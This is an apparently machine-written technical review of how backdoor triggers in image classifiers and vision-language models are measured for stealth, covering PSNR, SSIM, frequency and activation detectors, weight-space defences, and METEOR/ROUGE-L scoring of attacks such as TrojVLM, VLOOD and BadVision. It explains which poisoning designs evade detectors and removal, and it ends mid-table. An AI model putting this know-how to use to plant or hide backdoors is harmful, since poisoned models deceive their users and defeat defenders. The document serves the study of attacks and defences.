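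Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, argue for using SSIM to limit how much an attack changes an image. They compared their attack with the elastic net attack, which limits a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. In one example, the elastic net attack altered a handwritten 3 until it was nearly unrecognisable, with an SSIM of 0.39. Their attack started from that image and searched for a version with a higher SSIM, reaching 0.58, and the digit became easy to read. The ℓ2 norms were almost identical (2.69 and 2.67), which corresponds to PSNRs of 20.3 and 20.4 dB, so PSNR would not have shown the improvement.

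Hameed and György found a similar benefit on CIFAR-10. Against the strongest defence they tested, 4.5% of the successful elastic net images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack. When only images with an SSIM of at least 0.9 counted, the SSIM attack succeeded about 20 percentage points more often. Because the attack optimises SSIM, the pictures are more important evidence than these scores. Hameed and György judged the pictures on their own, without a panel of observers.

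They also wanted only that people could still recognise the object, not that the changes be invisible, and considered an SSIM of about 0.7 sufficient for that on CIFAR-10. SSIM worked well for automatically filtering out images that an attack had destroyed. But they acknowledge that some changes were still visible at an SSIM of 0.95 or higher, and most of the triggers described as imperceptible or well hidden score below 0.95.

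## Does a high score mean that automated detectors miss the perturbation?

A high PSNR or SSIM does not mean that a detector will miss the perturbation. PSNR measures the size of a change, whereas most detectors test whether an image, the activations it causes or the trained model is statistically unusual. Even a very small change can be unusual in this sense. Some detectors also miss changes that people see easily.

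### Finding a faint pattern

Suppose a trigger adds 1 to half of the values in a 224 × 224 colour image and subtracts 1 from the other half, in the same pattern for every image. The MSE is 1, so the PSNR is 48.1 dB, well above the 24 to 40 dB that several papers offer as evidence of stealth.

A defender who knows the arrangement can multiply each pixel value by the +1 or −1 at the same position and add up the products. Engineers call this a matched filter. Assume that the rest of the image behaves like independent random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. In a clean image, the products mostly cancel, and the total varies around zero with a standard deviation of 20 × √150,528, or about 7,760. In a triggered image, each of the 150,528 values adds 1 to the total. Measured in standard deviations, the distance between the two cases is:

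150,528 / (20 × √150,528) = √150,528 / 20 ≈ 19.4

With a threshold halfway between the two cases, the filter would misjudge fewer than one image in 10²¹.

A single pixel value carries almost no evidence, since a change of 1 disappears in noise of 20, but the filter pools the evidence from all of them. If a trigger changes each of N values by a levels, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the separation is a√N/σ. PSNR depends only on a. Halving a adds 6 dB and halves the separation, so PSNR does track detectability as long as the pattern, the images and the detector stay the same. Changing any of these can make the same PSNR mean something very different:

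| Situation | PSNR (dB) | Separation (standard deviations) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known pattern, 224 × 224 image | 48.1 | 19.4 | 1.00 |
| Known pattern, 32 × 32 image | 48.1 | 2.8 | 0.97 |
| Known smooth pattern, 224 × 224 image whose neighbouring pixels vary together | 48.1 | 2.4 | 0.96 |
| Unknown pattern, 224 × 224 image | 48.1 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the noise is no longer assumed to be independent, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike. Instead, both the noise and the trigger are assumed to be constant within each 8 × 8 block, so the filter has only one independent piece of evidence for every 64 values. If the trigger instead had as many +1s as −1s in each block, the noise would cancel completely, and even a single block would reveal the trigger. Fine patterns therefore stand out in photographs much more than smooth ones of the same size.

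In the last row, the defender doesn't know the pattern and can only check whether the image varies more than it should. The trigger raises the variance from 400 to 401. This is barely noticeable even if the defender knows the clean value exactly, and the variance of real photographs differs from one to the next by far more than that.

A defender with many images can detect a fixed trigger more easily by averaging them. Averaging 400 images that carry the same pattern cuts the noise at each position from 20 to 1, so the pattern begins to show. Image-specific perturbations are harder to find this way because averaging removes them along with the noise, but they may still share some statistical property that a program can learn.

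### Traces in the image

Research on steganography, which hides a message inside an ordinary-looking file, and steganalysis, which tries to detect it, established the same point long before backdoor attacks on neural networks. One old method replaces the last binary digit of every pixel value with a digit of the message. This changes about half of the values by 1, which gives a PSNR of 51.1 dB, and no viewer would notice.

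But the replacement only swaps values within fixed pairs, such as 100 and 101, so it evens out how often the two occur. If 900 pixels had the value 100 and 700 had the value 101, a full-length random message would leave about 800 of each. A program can count the values and detect that too many pairs have nearly equal counts, without the original image or the message. Some backdoor attacks use steganography directly. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, describes ISSBA as embedding its trigger this way.

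In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) looked for traces that backdoor triggers in general leave in an image's frequency spectrum. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, and high frequencies describe fine detail and sharp edges. Low frequencies dominate in natural photographs, where the average strength falls roughly with the square of the frequency.

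All eight triggers examined added unusually strong high frequencies, though for different reasons. A pasted square has sharp edges. Blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Faint optimised noise is itself a fine-grained pattern, and networks that generate faces leave high-frequency traces when they enlarge an image.

Zeng and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate clean spectra from altered ones. They didn't show it any of the triggers. Instead, they altered clean images with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, and tested the classifier on the real triggers afterwards. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the pixel values themselves. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

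| Trigger | Detected from frequencies | Detected from pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Noise with a limit on its total size (ℓ2) | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Noise with a limit on the number of changed values (ℓ0) | 100% | 0.00% |

The paper counts the two noise triggers as invisible and the white square as visible, yet the frequency classifier missed the square more often than either noise trigger. The pixel classifier missed the square almost every time. Half of the test images were clean, so the reported accuracies imply that each classifier wrongly flagged only about 2% of clean images.

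At those rates, a dataset of 10,000 images that included 100 with the ℓ2 trigger would produce about 330 alarms, 100 of them correct. The rates in *Hide and Seek* implied that when people flagged images without seeing the originals, fewer than 3% of the flagged images would be altered. The program's flags were much more likely to be correct than people's, although the two studies used different mixtures of images and attacks.

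The detector was less reliable on unfamiliar images. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to German traffic signs, it still caught nearly all the triggers, but its accuracy fell to about 68%, which implies that it flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training based on 100 clean signs cut this false-positive rate to about 17%, but detection of the Blend trigger fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. A detection rate from one dataset doesn't carry over to another, even with the same trigger.

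Detection also depends on the kind of trigger. Zeng and colleagues made a smooth trigger with no high-frequency traces, and their detector could not find it even after further training on a different smoothed pattern. After they added the smooth trigger itself to the training data, the detector reached 82.49% accuracy on it. It also detected 89.37% of images with smoothed patterns it had not been trained on.

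### Similar scores, different detection rates

Gao and colleagues ran a detector of this kind on five attacks and also reported PSNR and SSIM for each. The scores below are for CIFAR-10. The paper gives a single detection rate per attack.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUBA (their own) | 37.98 | 0.977 | 49.96% |
| WaNet | 33.98 | 0.966 | 68.95% |
| BadNets | 30.19 | 0.970 | 91.72% |
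| FIBA | 29.46 | 0.962 | 58.2% |
| Blend | 18.96 | 0.862 | 96.41% |

BadNets and FIBA have almost the same PSNR and SSIM scores, but the detector caught BadNets far more often. On all four datasets that Gao and colleagues tested, BadNets had a higher SSIM than FIBA, and on three it also had a higher PSNR. The attack that seemed stealthier by these scores was therefore usually the easier one to detect. FIBA's trigger lies in the low frequencies, where this detector finds little.

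The rank correlation between PSNR and the detection rate is −0.7, so attacks with a higher PSNR tended to be detected less often. But with only five attacks, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance, and the two attacks at the extremes account for much of it.

Gao and colleagues take DUBA's detection rate of just under 50% as a sign that it evades the detector. Whether it does depends on the false-alarm rate, which is missing from their table. If the detector flagged only 2% of clean images, as Zeng and colleagues' detector did on CIFAR-10, it would catch nearly half of the poisoned images and probably reveal the whole attack.

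### Traces in activations and predictions

A trigger works only if it changes the model's prediction, so even a small difference in the pixels must become a large difference somewhere between the input and the output. Several detectors look for that larger difference inside the model rather than in the image.

Spectral Signatures examines the training images of one class at a time. It takes the activations R(x) that each image x produces in a late layer and subtracts their average R̂ over the class. It then uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each image gets the score:

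τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)²

If some images in the class carry a trigger, they tend to lie far out along this direction, so the defender removes the images with the highest scores. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that it removed many, and often all, of the corrupted images. After retraining, the model's misclassification rate on triggered images was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

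The spectral signature calculation doesn't use pixels or an original image. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, for which PSNR is undefined.

Spectral Signatures can also fail completely. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on about 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and supplied the affected class. It flagged 135 images, but in most of the tests none of them were poisoned. Choosing 135 at random would have caught around 16 poisoned images. The poisoned images therefore seem to have been more typical of the class, by this measure, than many clean ones. The paper reports little separation between the two groups in the model's activations.

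*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduced Beatrix, a detector that examines how features occur together. For every pair of features in a layer, Beatrix multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products, which gives a table called a Gram matrix. It compares a new input's matrix with those of clean images from the class the model predicts. An input can therefore stand out for activating an unusual combination of features, even if each feature's activation is ordinary.

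STRIP superimposes other images on a suspect input and uses only the model's predictions for the mixtures. To measure how steady the predictions are, it computes the entropy of each one, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. Entropy is low when the model is confident in one class, so STRIP flags inputs whose average entropy over the mixtures is low.

The FTrojan attack shows that PSNR and SSIM are poor predictors of whether automated detectors miss a perturbation. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, report a PSNR of 40.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.995 for the FTrojan trigger on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

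| Dataset | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Triggered inputs flagged by STRIP | Clean inputs flagged by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.9 | 0.995 | 22.60% | 10.95% |
| German traffic signs | 40.9 | 0.995 | 2.00% | 4.10% |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP flagged triggered inputs about twice as often as clean ones, so it could partly tell them apart. On the traffic signs, it flagged clean inputs more often than triggered ones. The attack did well against STRIP on both datasets, but readers can't infer this difference from the PSNR and SSIM scores.

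### Traces in the weights

A defender may have only the finished model, with no altered images. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether backdoors leave traces in the model's weights. It tests 12 existing attacks and a new one of its own, Grond, against 17 defences, though not every attack against every defence.

To look for the marks, they measured how much each channel of the network responds to the trigger. If f is the output of one channel, x a clean image and x′ the same image with the trigger, the measure is the average over a set D of clean images:

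TAC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂

In models backdoored by existing attacks, a few channels had much higher TAC values than any channel in a clean model. For each of ten of the attacks, Xu and colleagues found a TAC cut-off above which switching off channels removed the backdoor and kept most of the ordinary accuracy. This works only for analysis, because a defender would need the trigger to compute TAC.

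Practical defences have to find such channels indirectly. Pruning methods disable suspicious channels, and fine-tuning methods retrain the model to weaken them. Xu and colleagues tested four pruning and five fine-tuning methods against each attack on CIFAR-10 and measured the remaining attack success rate.

| Attack | Before defence | After pruning (average) | After fine-tuning (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
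| BadNets (visible square) | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% |
| Blend (visible picture) | 100% | 39.71% | 62.04% |
| WaNet (faint warp) | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% |
| BppAttack (reduced colours) | 99.93% | 7.39% | 8.08% |
| Grond (noise, budget of 8) | 98.04% | 91.71% | 93.44% |

The defences removed the two attacks with faint triggers almost entirely, while the two with visible triggers partly survived. Xu and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger changes the image so little that the network must rely on a few very influential features, which are easier to find. The pattern didn't hold on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where WaNet kept an average success rate of 49.24% after three defences, against 31.04% for BadNets.

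All 12 existing attacks failed against at least one of the nine methods on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method, left every attack with a success rate of at most 24%. These methods repair a model without establishing whether it contained a backdoor, so the results show that the attacks resist removal poorly, not that they can be detected. For an attacker who wants the backdoor to last, removal has much the same effect as detection.

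Grond provides the clearest evidence that a trigger's score alone doesn't determine whether an attack survives a defense. Xu and colleagues tested the same kind of trigger with and without an additional training step. After one of the pruning methods, the attack succeeded 87.89% of the time with the step and 3.97% of the time without it. In both cases, the trigger could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.07 dB.

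The share of poisoned training images made a similar difference. A defence called CT trains a model on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about ordinary content but not the link between a trigger and its label, so CT flags any image whose dataset label the model still predicts. When Grond poisoned 5% of the training set, CT flagged 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and 1.4% of the clean ones. When Grond poisoned 2.5%, CT flagged 9.2% of the poisoned images (115 of 1,250) and 14.8% of the clean ones.

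Five programs that inspect a finished model also missed most models backdoored with Grond. Xu and colleagues trained 20 such models at each of three poisoning rates, and no program identified more than five of the 20 at any rate. They ran this test only on Grond, so it does not show how well the programs would detect the other attacks.

### A stealth score for the model

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, propose a stealth score based on mutual information instead of the image's appearance. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They estimate it between the network's last hidden layer and the input, and between that layer and the prediction.

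Liu and colleagues make both estimates at several stages of training, for the attacker's target class and for the other classes. The score is the average absolute difference between the target class and the rest. They count a lower score as stealthier because it means that the network processes the poisoned class more like an ordinary one.

| Attack (CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned) | Stealth score (lower is stealthier) |
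|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2820 |
| WaNet | 0.3995 |
| Blend | 0.4438 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.4742 |
| FTrojan | 0.5498 |

In this study, FTrojan had the worst stealth score despite a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of 1.00. BadNets had the best stealth score, although its PSNR and SSIM were low and its LPIPS was high. Liu and colleagues think the network learns BadNets' fixed square quickly while still processing the rest of the picture, so it keeps about as much information from poisoned images as from clean ones.

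The attacks' ranking depends on the conditions. A sixth attack, Label-Consistent, scored 0.5281 in the same experiment. It beat BadNets when the attackers poisoned fewer images (0.4648 against 0.4799) and on a dataset of house numbers (0.4926 against 0.5318). Label-Consistent poisons only images from the target class, so a direct comparison is difficult.

A good stealth score does not mean that detectors will miss the attack either. Liu and colleagues did not test the score as a detector, and calculating it requires knowing which images are poisoned. Other methods can detect BadNets easily. Neural Cleanse checks whether an unusually small change to any input can make the model predict a particular class, and treats an anomaly index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Gao and colleagues obtained an index of 4.28 for BadNets, the highest of their five attacks, against 0.76 for a clean model. An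 attack can therefore leave little of the trace that the information score measures and still leave plenty of another kind.

### Visible changes that a detector misses

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial examples separately on people and on automated detectors. They ran four attacks that made a classifier mistake cats for dogs. For each attack, they trained a detector to separate the frequency spectra of 150 altered images from those of unaltered ones. They also asked 127 people to rate single images from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible).

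| Attack | AUROC of the detector | Altered images rated 0 or 1 by people |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE (their own) | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 8.94% |

The Square Attack was easy for both people and the detector to spot, but their results differed on the two versions of SimBA. More than half of the ratings for ordinary SimBA were "very much visible", but the detector did only somewhat better than chance on it. SimBA-DCT was the hardest of the four for people to notice, with ratings close to those of unaltered images, but the detector did slightly better on it than on ordinary SimBA.

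The gap between 0.63 and 0.73 is not firm evidence that SimBA-DCT is easier to detect, because both figures have an uncertainty of 0.12. The evidence that SimBA is visible to people but largely escapes this detector is stronger, since it relies only on SimBA's own results in the survey and the detector test. However, the two tests did not use the same images. The perturbation budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.1 for the detector and 0.05 for the survey, so people rated the fainter versions. They would presumably have found the stronger versions, which the detector struggled with, even easier to see.

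All four attacks in the detector test had the same budget, which guarantees a PSNR of at least 20 dB, yet the detector's AUROC ranged from chance to nearly perfect. Panebianco and colleagues trained the detector on examples of the attack it had to find, an advantage that a real defender may lack. Its failure on ECLIPSE applies only to detectors that examine the spectrum, and other kinds might succeed.

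They also compared ECLIPSE with a modified version of it. The detector's AUROC was 0.50 for the original, no better than chance, and 0.68 for the modified version. But more than half of the participants who compared the two found the original more visible.

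## What do METEOR and ROUGE-L add in attacks on vision-language models?

METEOR and ROUGE-L measure how closely generated text matches text that people have written. Researchers use them to evaluate attacks on vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. The scores help show whether an attack that changes the part of an answer the attacker cares about has also spoilt the rest. Neither score uses the altered image, so they can't make up for the weaknesses of PSNR and SSIM.

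### Why attack success rate is not enough

A classifier outputs a single label, which either is the attacker's choice or isn't. A VLM writes whole sentences, and an attacker may want it to insert a fixed phrase into its description of a triggered image while still describing everything else correctly. ASR counts how many outputs contain the phrase but doesn't measure whether the rest of the description is correct.

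An attack can have a high ASR even when its captions have little in common with human ones. *TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests two attacks on BLIP-2, an open VLM, using Flickr8k, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. Blended, originally an attack on image classifiers, put the attacker's phrase into every triggered caption, for an ASR of 100%. The paper's own backdoor, also called TrojVLM, reached 97.9%. But Blended scored only 4.5 on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, because its captions shared hardly any distinctive words with them. TrojVLM scored 114.3, close to the model's 113.5 before any attack.

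### How the scores compare two sentences

Lin (2004) introduced ROUGE-L in *ROUGE* to evaluate summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has L words, the generated text n and the reference m, then precision is P = L/n, recall is R = L/m, and the score is:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

A larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1 the formula reduces to 2L/(n + m), known as F1.

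Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR, in a paper of the same name, for machine translation. It pairs up identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms. Precision and recall are the shares of words in the generated text and the reference that have a partner. METEOR combines them with nine times as much weight on recall:

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

It then penalises broken word order. A chunk is a run of matched words that stand next to each other, in the same order, in both texts. The more chunks there are, the lower the score:

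METEOR = F × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³]

The table scores four captions against the reference "a dog runs on the beach".

| Caption | ROUGE-L (F1) | METEOR (original formula, with stemming) |
|---|---|---|
| a dog is running on the beach | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| a cat runs on the beach | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| a man sits on the sofa | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| a dog is running on the beach + three unrelated words | 0.63 | 0.92 |

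The correct caption at the top shares "a dog on the beach" with the reference, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 5 / (7 + 6) = 0.77. The caption with the cat also shares five words but is one word shorter, so it gets 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. A caption with the wrong animal therefore gets a higher ROUGE-L than a correct one.

METEOR ranks the correct caption above the one with the cat because its stemming matches "running" with "runs". All six reference words then have a match, so recall is 1 and precision is 6/7. The word "is" splits the matches into two chunks, which lowers the score slightly. Without stemming, the correct caption would score only 0.79, below the one with the cat.

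The caption about a man on a sofa has nothing to do with the scene, but it still gets half the maximum ROUGE-L score because it shares the words "a", "on" and "the" with the reference caption.

Attack papers usually also report BLEU and CIDEr. BLEU measures how many of the generated word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in the references, and penalizes text that is too short. CIDEr also compares short word sequences but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "beach" counts for more than "on the".

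Papers normally report METEOR and ROUGE-L scores multiplied by 100. On Flickr8k, the unattacked BLIP-2 model scores 30.8 on METEOR and 60.6 on ROUGE-L. These are well below the scores of the correct caption in the example because people describe the same picture in different ways. Later versions of METEOR use different weights from the original, so a paper should name the version it uses.

METEOR and ROUGE-L are less reliable on a single sentence than when averaged over many images. Caption datasets usually include several human captions for each image, which gives a correct caption more chances to match, and averaging reduces the effect of chance differences in wording. However, it doesn't help with an error that the model makes every time. Both scores also take little compute and are repeatable.

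### Removing the attacker's text before scoring

Adding three unrelated words to the correct caption lowers its ROUGE-L from 0.77 to 0.63. METEOR falls less because it gives precision little weight. Without a correction for this, a backdoor that always inserted its phrase would score worse than one that often failed to insert it, even if their captions described the pictures equally well.

Lyu and colleagues therefore delete the target text from triggered outputs before they score them. Their evaluation of TrojVLM has three parts:

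- Utility on clean inputs: they score the outputs as they are.
- Utility on triggered inputs: they delete the target text if it is present, then score what remains.
- ASR: they count the triggered outputs that contain the exact target text.

They tried three target texts: the word "banana", a sentence announcing the attack, and a web address. These are the results on Flickr8k:

| Target text | METEOR, clean | ROUGE-L, clean | METEOR, triggered | ROUGE-L, triggered | ASR |
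|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unattacked model) | 30.8 | 60.6 | – | – | – |
| Word | 31.1 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 61.3 | 97.6% |
| Sentence | 31.4 | 61.4 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 97.9% |
| Web address | 31.0 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 61.0 | 98.8% |

This is good evidence that, on average, the backdoor did little harm to the rest of the caption. The backdoored models even scored higher than the unattacked one on clean images. However, they started from the unattacked model and were trained further on captioning, which could have masked some damage.

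With the sentence as target, adding the trigger raised BLEU from 36.3 to 38.8 but lowered METEOR from 31.4 to 30.5. The captions might have left out some detail, which would lower recall but could leave precision intact, and METEOR weights recall more heavily than precision. Reporting only BLEU would make the trigger appear to improve the captions.

Average scores can also change little when some outputs are nonsense. When Lyu and colleagues left out the part of their training that preserves meaning, the model could produce phrases such as "eating a spoon" or repeat the target text. Yet METEOR on triggered images fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the target text, and ROUGE-L by 0.7 to 2.7. A small drop is expected if such phrases are rare, but a reader who saw one might still become suspicious.

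Deleting the target text before scoring removes the most conspicuous part of the output. The three targets get almost the same scores, although some would attract far more attention than others. A stray "banana" might pass for an ordinary mistake, but "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" would alert anyone. Lyu and colleagues argue that keeping the remaining text coherent ensures "that the presence of the backdoor is discreet". Their scores support the claim that the remaining text is coherent, but they don't show that the backdoor is discreet, because they leave out the words that would reveal it.

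### Why clean and triggered images need separate scores

VLOOD is a later backdoor attack that doesn't need the model's original training data. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) evaluates it in the same way and also reports ASR on clean inputs, which should be zero. The table compares VLOOD with two older attacks on BLIP-2, again on Flickr8k.

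| Attack | METEOR, clean | ROUGE-L, clean | METEOR, triggered | ROUGE-L, triggered | ASR, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unattacked model) | 30.8 | 60.6 | – | – | – |
| VLOOD | 30.6 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 59.3 | 99.9% |
| BadNets | 26.4 | 48.0 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 99.9% |
| Blended | 29.7 | 57.6 | 9.8 | 29.9 | 100% |

All three attacks almost always inserted the phrase, but only VLOOD kept captions close to their original quality on both clean and triggered images. BadNets did as well as VLOOD on triggered images but much worse on clean ones, so ordinary users might notice that the model had deteriorated. Blended did well on clean images but poorly on triggered ones, where its ROUGE-L of 29.9 was about half the normal value and its CIDEr of 6.9 was about 6% of normal. CIDEr shows the damage more clearly here because it gives little weight to common words.

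In the Flickr8k results for triggered images, BadNets matches VLOOD, and an attack that Lyu and colleagues call Poisoning beats it on BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr. These results don't support their claim that VLOOD's captions for triggered images are consistently better than those of the other attacks. VLOOD's advantage over these two is on clean images.

Text scores can fail to reveal an obvious fault even on clean images. In a simplified version of the attack, 62.7% of the captions for clean images contained the target phrase, "bad model with backdoor injection", but ROUGE-L was still 60.2. This is hard to explain if the researchers kept the phrase when scoring clean images, as they say they did. Adding the five-word phrase to a ten-word caption would reduce precision by a third. If precision and recall were both about 0.6 beforehand, ROUGE-L would fall by about 12 points on each affected caption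 and 7 or 8 points on average across all captions. Whatever the explanation, only the ASR on clean inputs reveals the fault.

VLMs also answer questions about images, not just caption them. When the answers are a word or two long, researchers use the VQA score, which measures agreement with human answers. On clean images, VLOOD lowered this score from 45.0 to 39.4 on the OK-VQA question set and from 66.1 to 60.9 on VQAv2. Its nearly unchanged caption scores therefore understate how much it reduces the model's overall utility.

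To check the caption scores, Lyu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the outputs, and its ratings generally rose with the scores. This supports using the scores to tell ruined captions from sound ones, but it is much weaker support for ranking two attacks whose scores differ by a single point.

An attack's effect on utility can also vary between models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested TrojVLM and VLOOD on two other VLMs. They measured ASR, as well as CIDEr on clean images from COCO, a larger caption dataset. On LLaVA-1.5, CIDEr was 125.23 after harmless fine-tuning, 107.66 with TrojVLM and 117.36 with VLOOD. On Qwen3-VL, VLOOD had an ASR of 99.80% but a CIDEr of only 24.97, while five other attacks had CIDEr scores between 66 and 79. In VLOOD's original test on BLIP-2, CIDEr on COCO was 135.1, slightly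 above the unattacked model's 134.7.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low score on Qwen3-VL to the extra objectives in VLOOD's training. Researchers may tune someone else's attack less carefully than its inventors did, so the result doesn't prove that VLOOD must damage this model. Still, it means that a claim of preserved utility holds only for the models on which someone has measured it.

Defenders need a utility score for the same reason. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3-VL model on clean data to remove a Blended backdoor, ASR in question answering fell from 97.46% to 0.20%. The VQA score also fell, from 83.56 to 8.66, a loss that ASR does not measure.

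### Triggers that leave the image unchanged

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two backdoors that respond to the content of ordinary photographs. PSNR and SSIM don't apply because nobody alters the image, but researchers can still use text scores such as METEOR and ROUGE-L to check whether the model otherwise behaves normally.

One of the backdoors inserts a fixed phrase when a chosen concept, such as a dog, is prominent in the picture. Shen and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and reported the caption scores as performance on the clean task:

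| Dataset | METEOR, before and after | ROUGE-L, before and after | CIDEr, before and after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 29.8 → 29.3 | 59.0 → 57.8 | 104.8 → 97.9 | 100% |
| Flickr30k | 28.5 → 27.7 | 56.9 → 55.2 | 92.9 → 83.8 | 95.8% |
| COCO | 31.2 → 30.3 | 60.7 → 58.1 | 137.8 → 118.0 | 100% |

On COCO, METEOR fell by 3%, ROUGE-L by 4% and CIDEr by 14%. The captions may have kept their general form while losing some of the rarer words that identify what is in a picture. Shen and colleagues consider that the attack preserves utility about as well as older ones, but on COCO the Blended and AnyDoor attacks both had an ASR of 100% with a CIDEr above 135.

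The other backdoor makes the model misname an object, such as calling a cat a dog. On COCO it had an ASR of 98.9%, while ROUGE-L was 57.6, compared with 60.7 for the unattacked model. Even on pictures of cats, the attacker's change would barely lower ROUGE-L. One wrong word in an otherwise perfect caption lowers the score by about 17 points if the caption has six words, but by only 5 if it has 20. Similarly, a small patch lowers PSNR less in a larger image.

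For this backdoor, ASR is also defined differently, as the share of cases in which the target concept is missing from the caption although the unattacked model mentioned it, whether or not the caption names a wrong animal instead. The ASR of 98.9% here and the 100% for the inserted phrase therefore measure different kinds of success. Shen and colleagues found that their backdoor mainly substituted another concept, whereas older attacks that they adapted to the same task mostly led to synonyms or omissions.

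### When the attacker wants a low score

A backdoor that inserts a phrase succeeds if the rest of the text still scores high after the phrase is removed. If the attacker instead wants to make the answer useless, success means a low score on triggered images, and there is no need to remove target text before scoring. In both cases the attacker wants high scores on clean images.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, present BadVision, which plants a backdoor in the part of a VLM that processes the image. Its untargeted version tries to make the model misunderstand any triggered picture. They measured its effect on LLaVA-1.5 with CIDEr for captions and VQA accuracy for questions:

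| Task | Clean encoder | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 91.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| Flickr captions (CIDEr) | 71.8 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| VizWiz captions (CIDEr) | 83.2 | 83.4 | 0.4 |
| GQA questions (accuracy, %) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 0.3 |
| VQAv2 questions (accuracy, %) | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.5 |

The middle column is essential because a model that performs badly on all images would also score low on triggered ones. Liu and Zhang found that BadEncoder, an older attack they adapted for comparison, made LLaVA perform badly even on images without a trigger, so its low scores on triggered images were not evidence that the trigger worked.

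BadVision also has a targeted version, which makes the model describe a picture the attacker chose. In one example, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus as a painting of a woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. A fluent but false caption like this should score low against the true captions, just as gibberish would. Liu and Zhang therefore distinguish the two with ASR, which counts an attack as successful when the caption includes the main concept of the chosen picture.

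A model that completely misunderstands an image may still score above zero. With the targeted backdoor active, LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of the questions in GQA and VQAv2 correctly. More than a third of these questions had only two possible answers, and the model got 54% of those right, which is close to chance. On open-ended questions its accuracy was 14.73%. An unrelated caption also gets some ROUGE-L credit for its common words, so researchers need to know what an uninformed answer would score before they treat the score left after an attack as evidence of understanding.

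### Text scores and the visibility of the trigger

These results do not depend on how the trigger looks. In the TrojVLM experiments, Lyu and colleagues tried six 20 × 20 pixel triggers: solid black, white and red, and random noise at three strengths, the weakest barely visible. They report that the attack worked with all six and that the captions kept their meaning.

In a 224 × 224 image, a black square trigger on a mid-grey area gives a PSNR of about 27 dB, while noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels in the same square gives about 55 dB. A model could therefore get the same METEOR and ROUGE-L scores with an obvious trigger as with one that almost nobody would see.

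## What does a table with all four scores show?

A backdoor in a VLM has to activate reliably, leave the rest of the answer intact and keep the altered image close to the original. A table that gives ASR, METEOR, ROUGE-L, PSNR and SSIM for each trigger setting lets readers check all three requirements together. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026), a preprint on three open VLMs, includes such a table. Its trigger mixes some of another picture's frequency content into each image, which spreads the change over the whole image.

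### The trade-off within one trigger

These are the results for InstructBLIP, one of the models. The percentages are the other picture's share of the mix, and the last three rows are for triggers confined to one range of frequencies.

| Trigger setting | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | METEOR | ROUGE-L | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | – | – | 0.557 | 0.552 | not reported |
| 5% | 32.96 | 0.935 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 31.6% |
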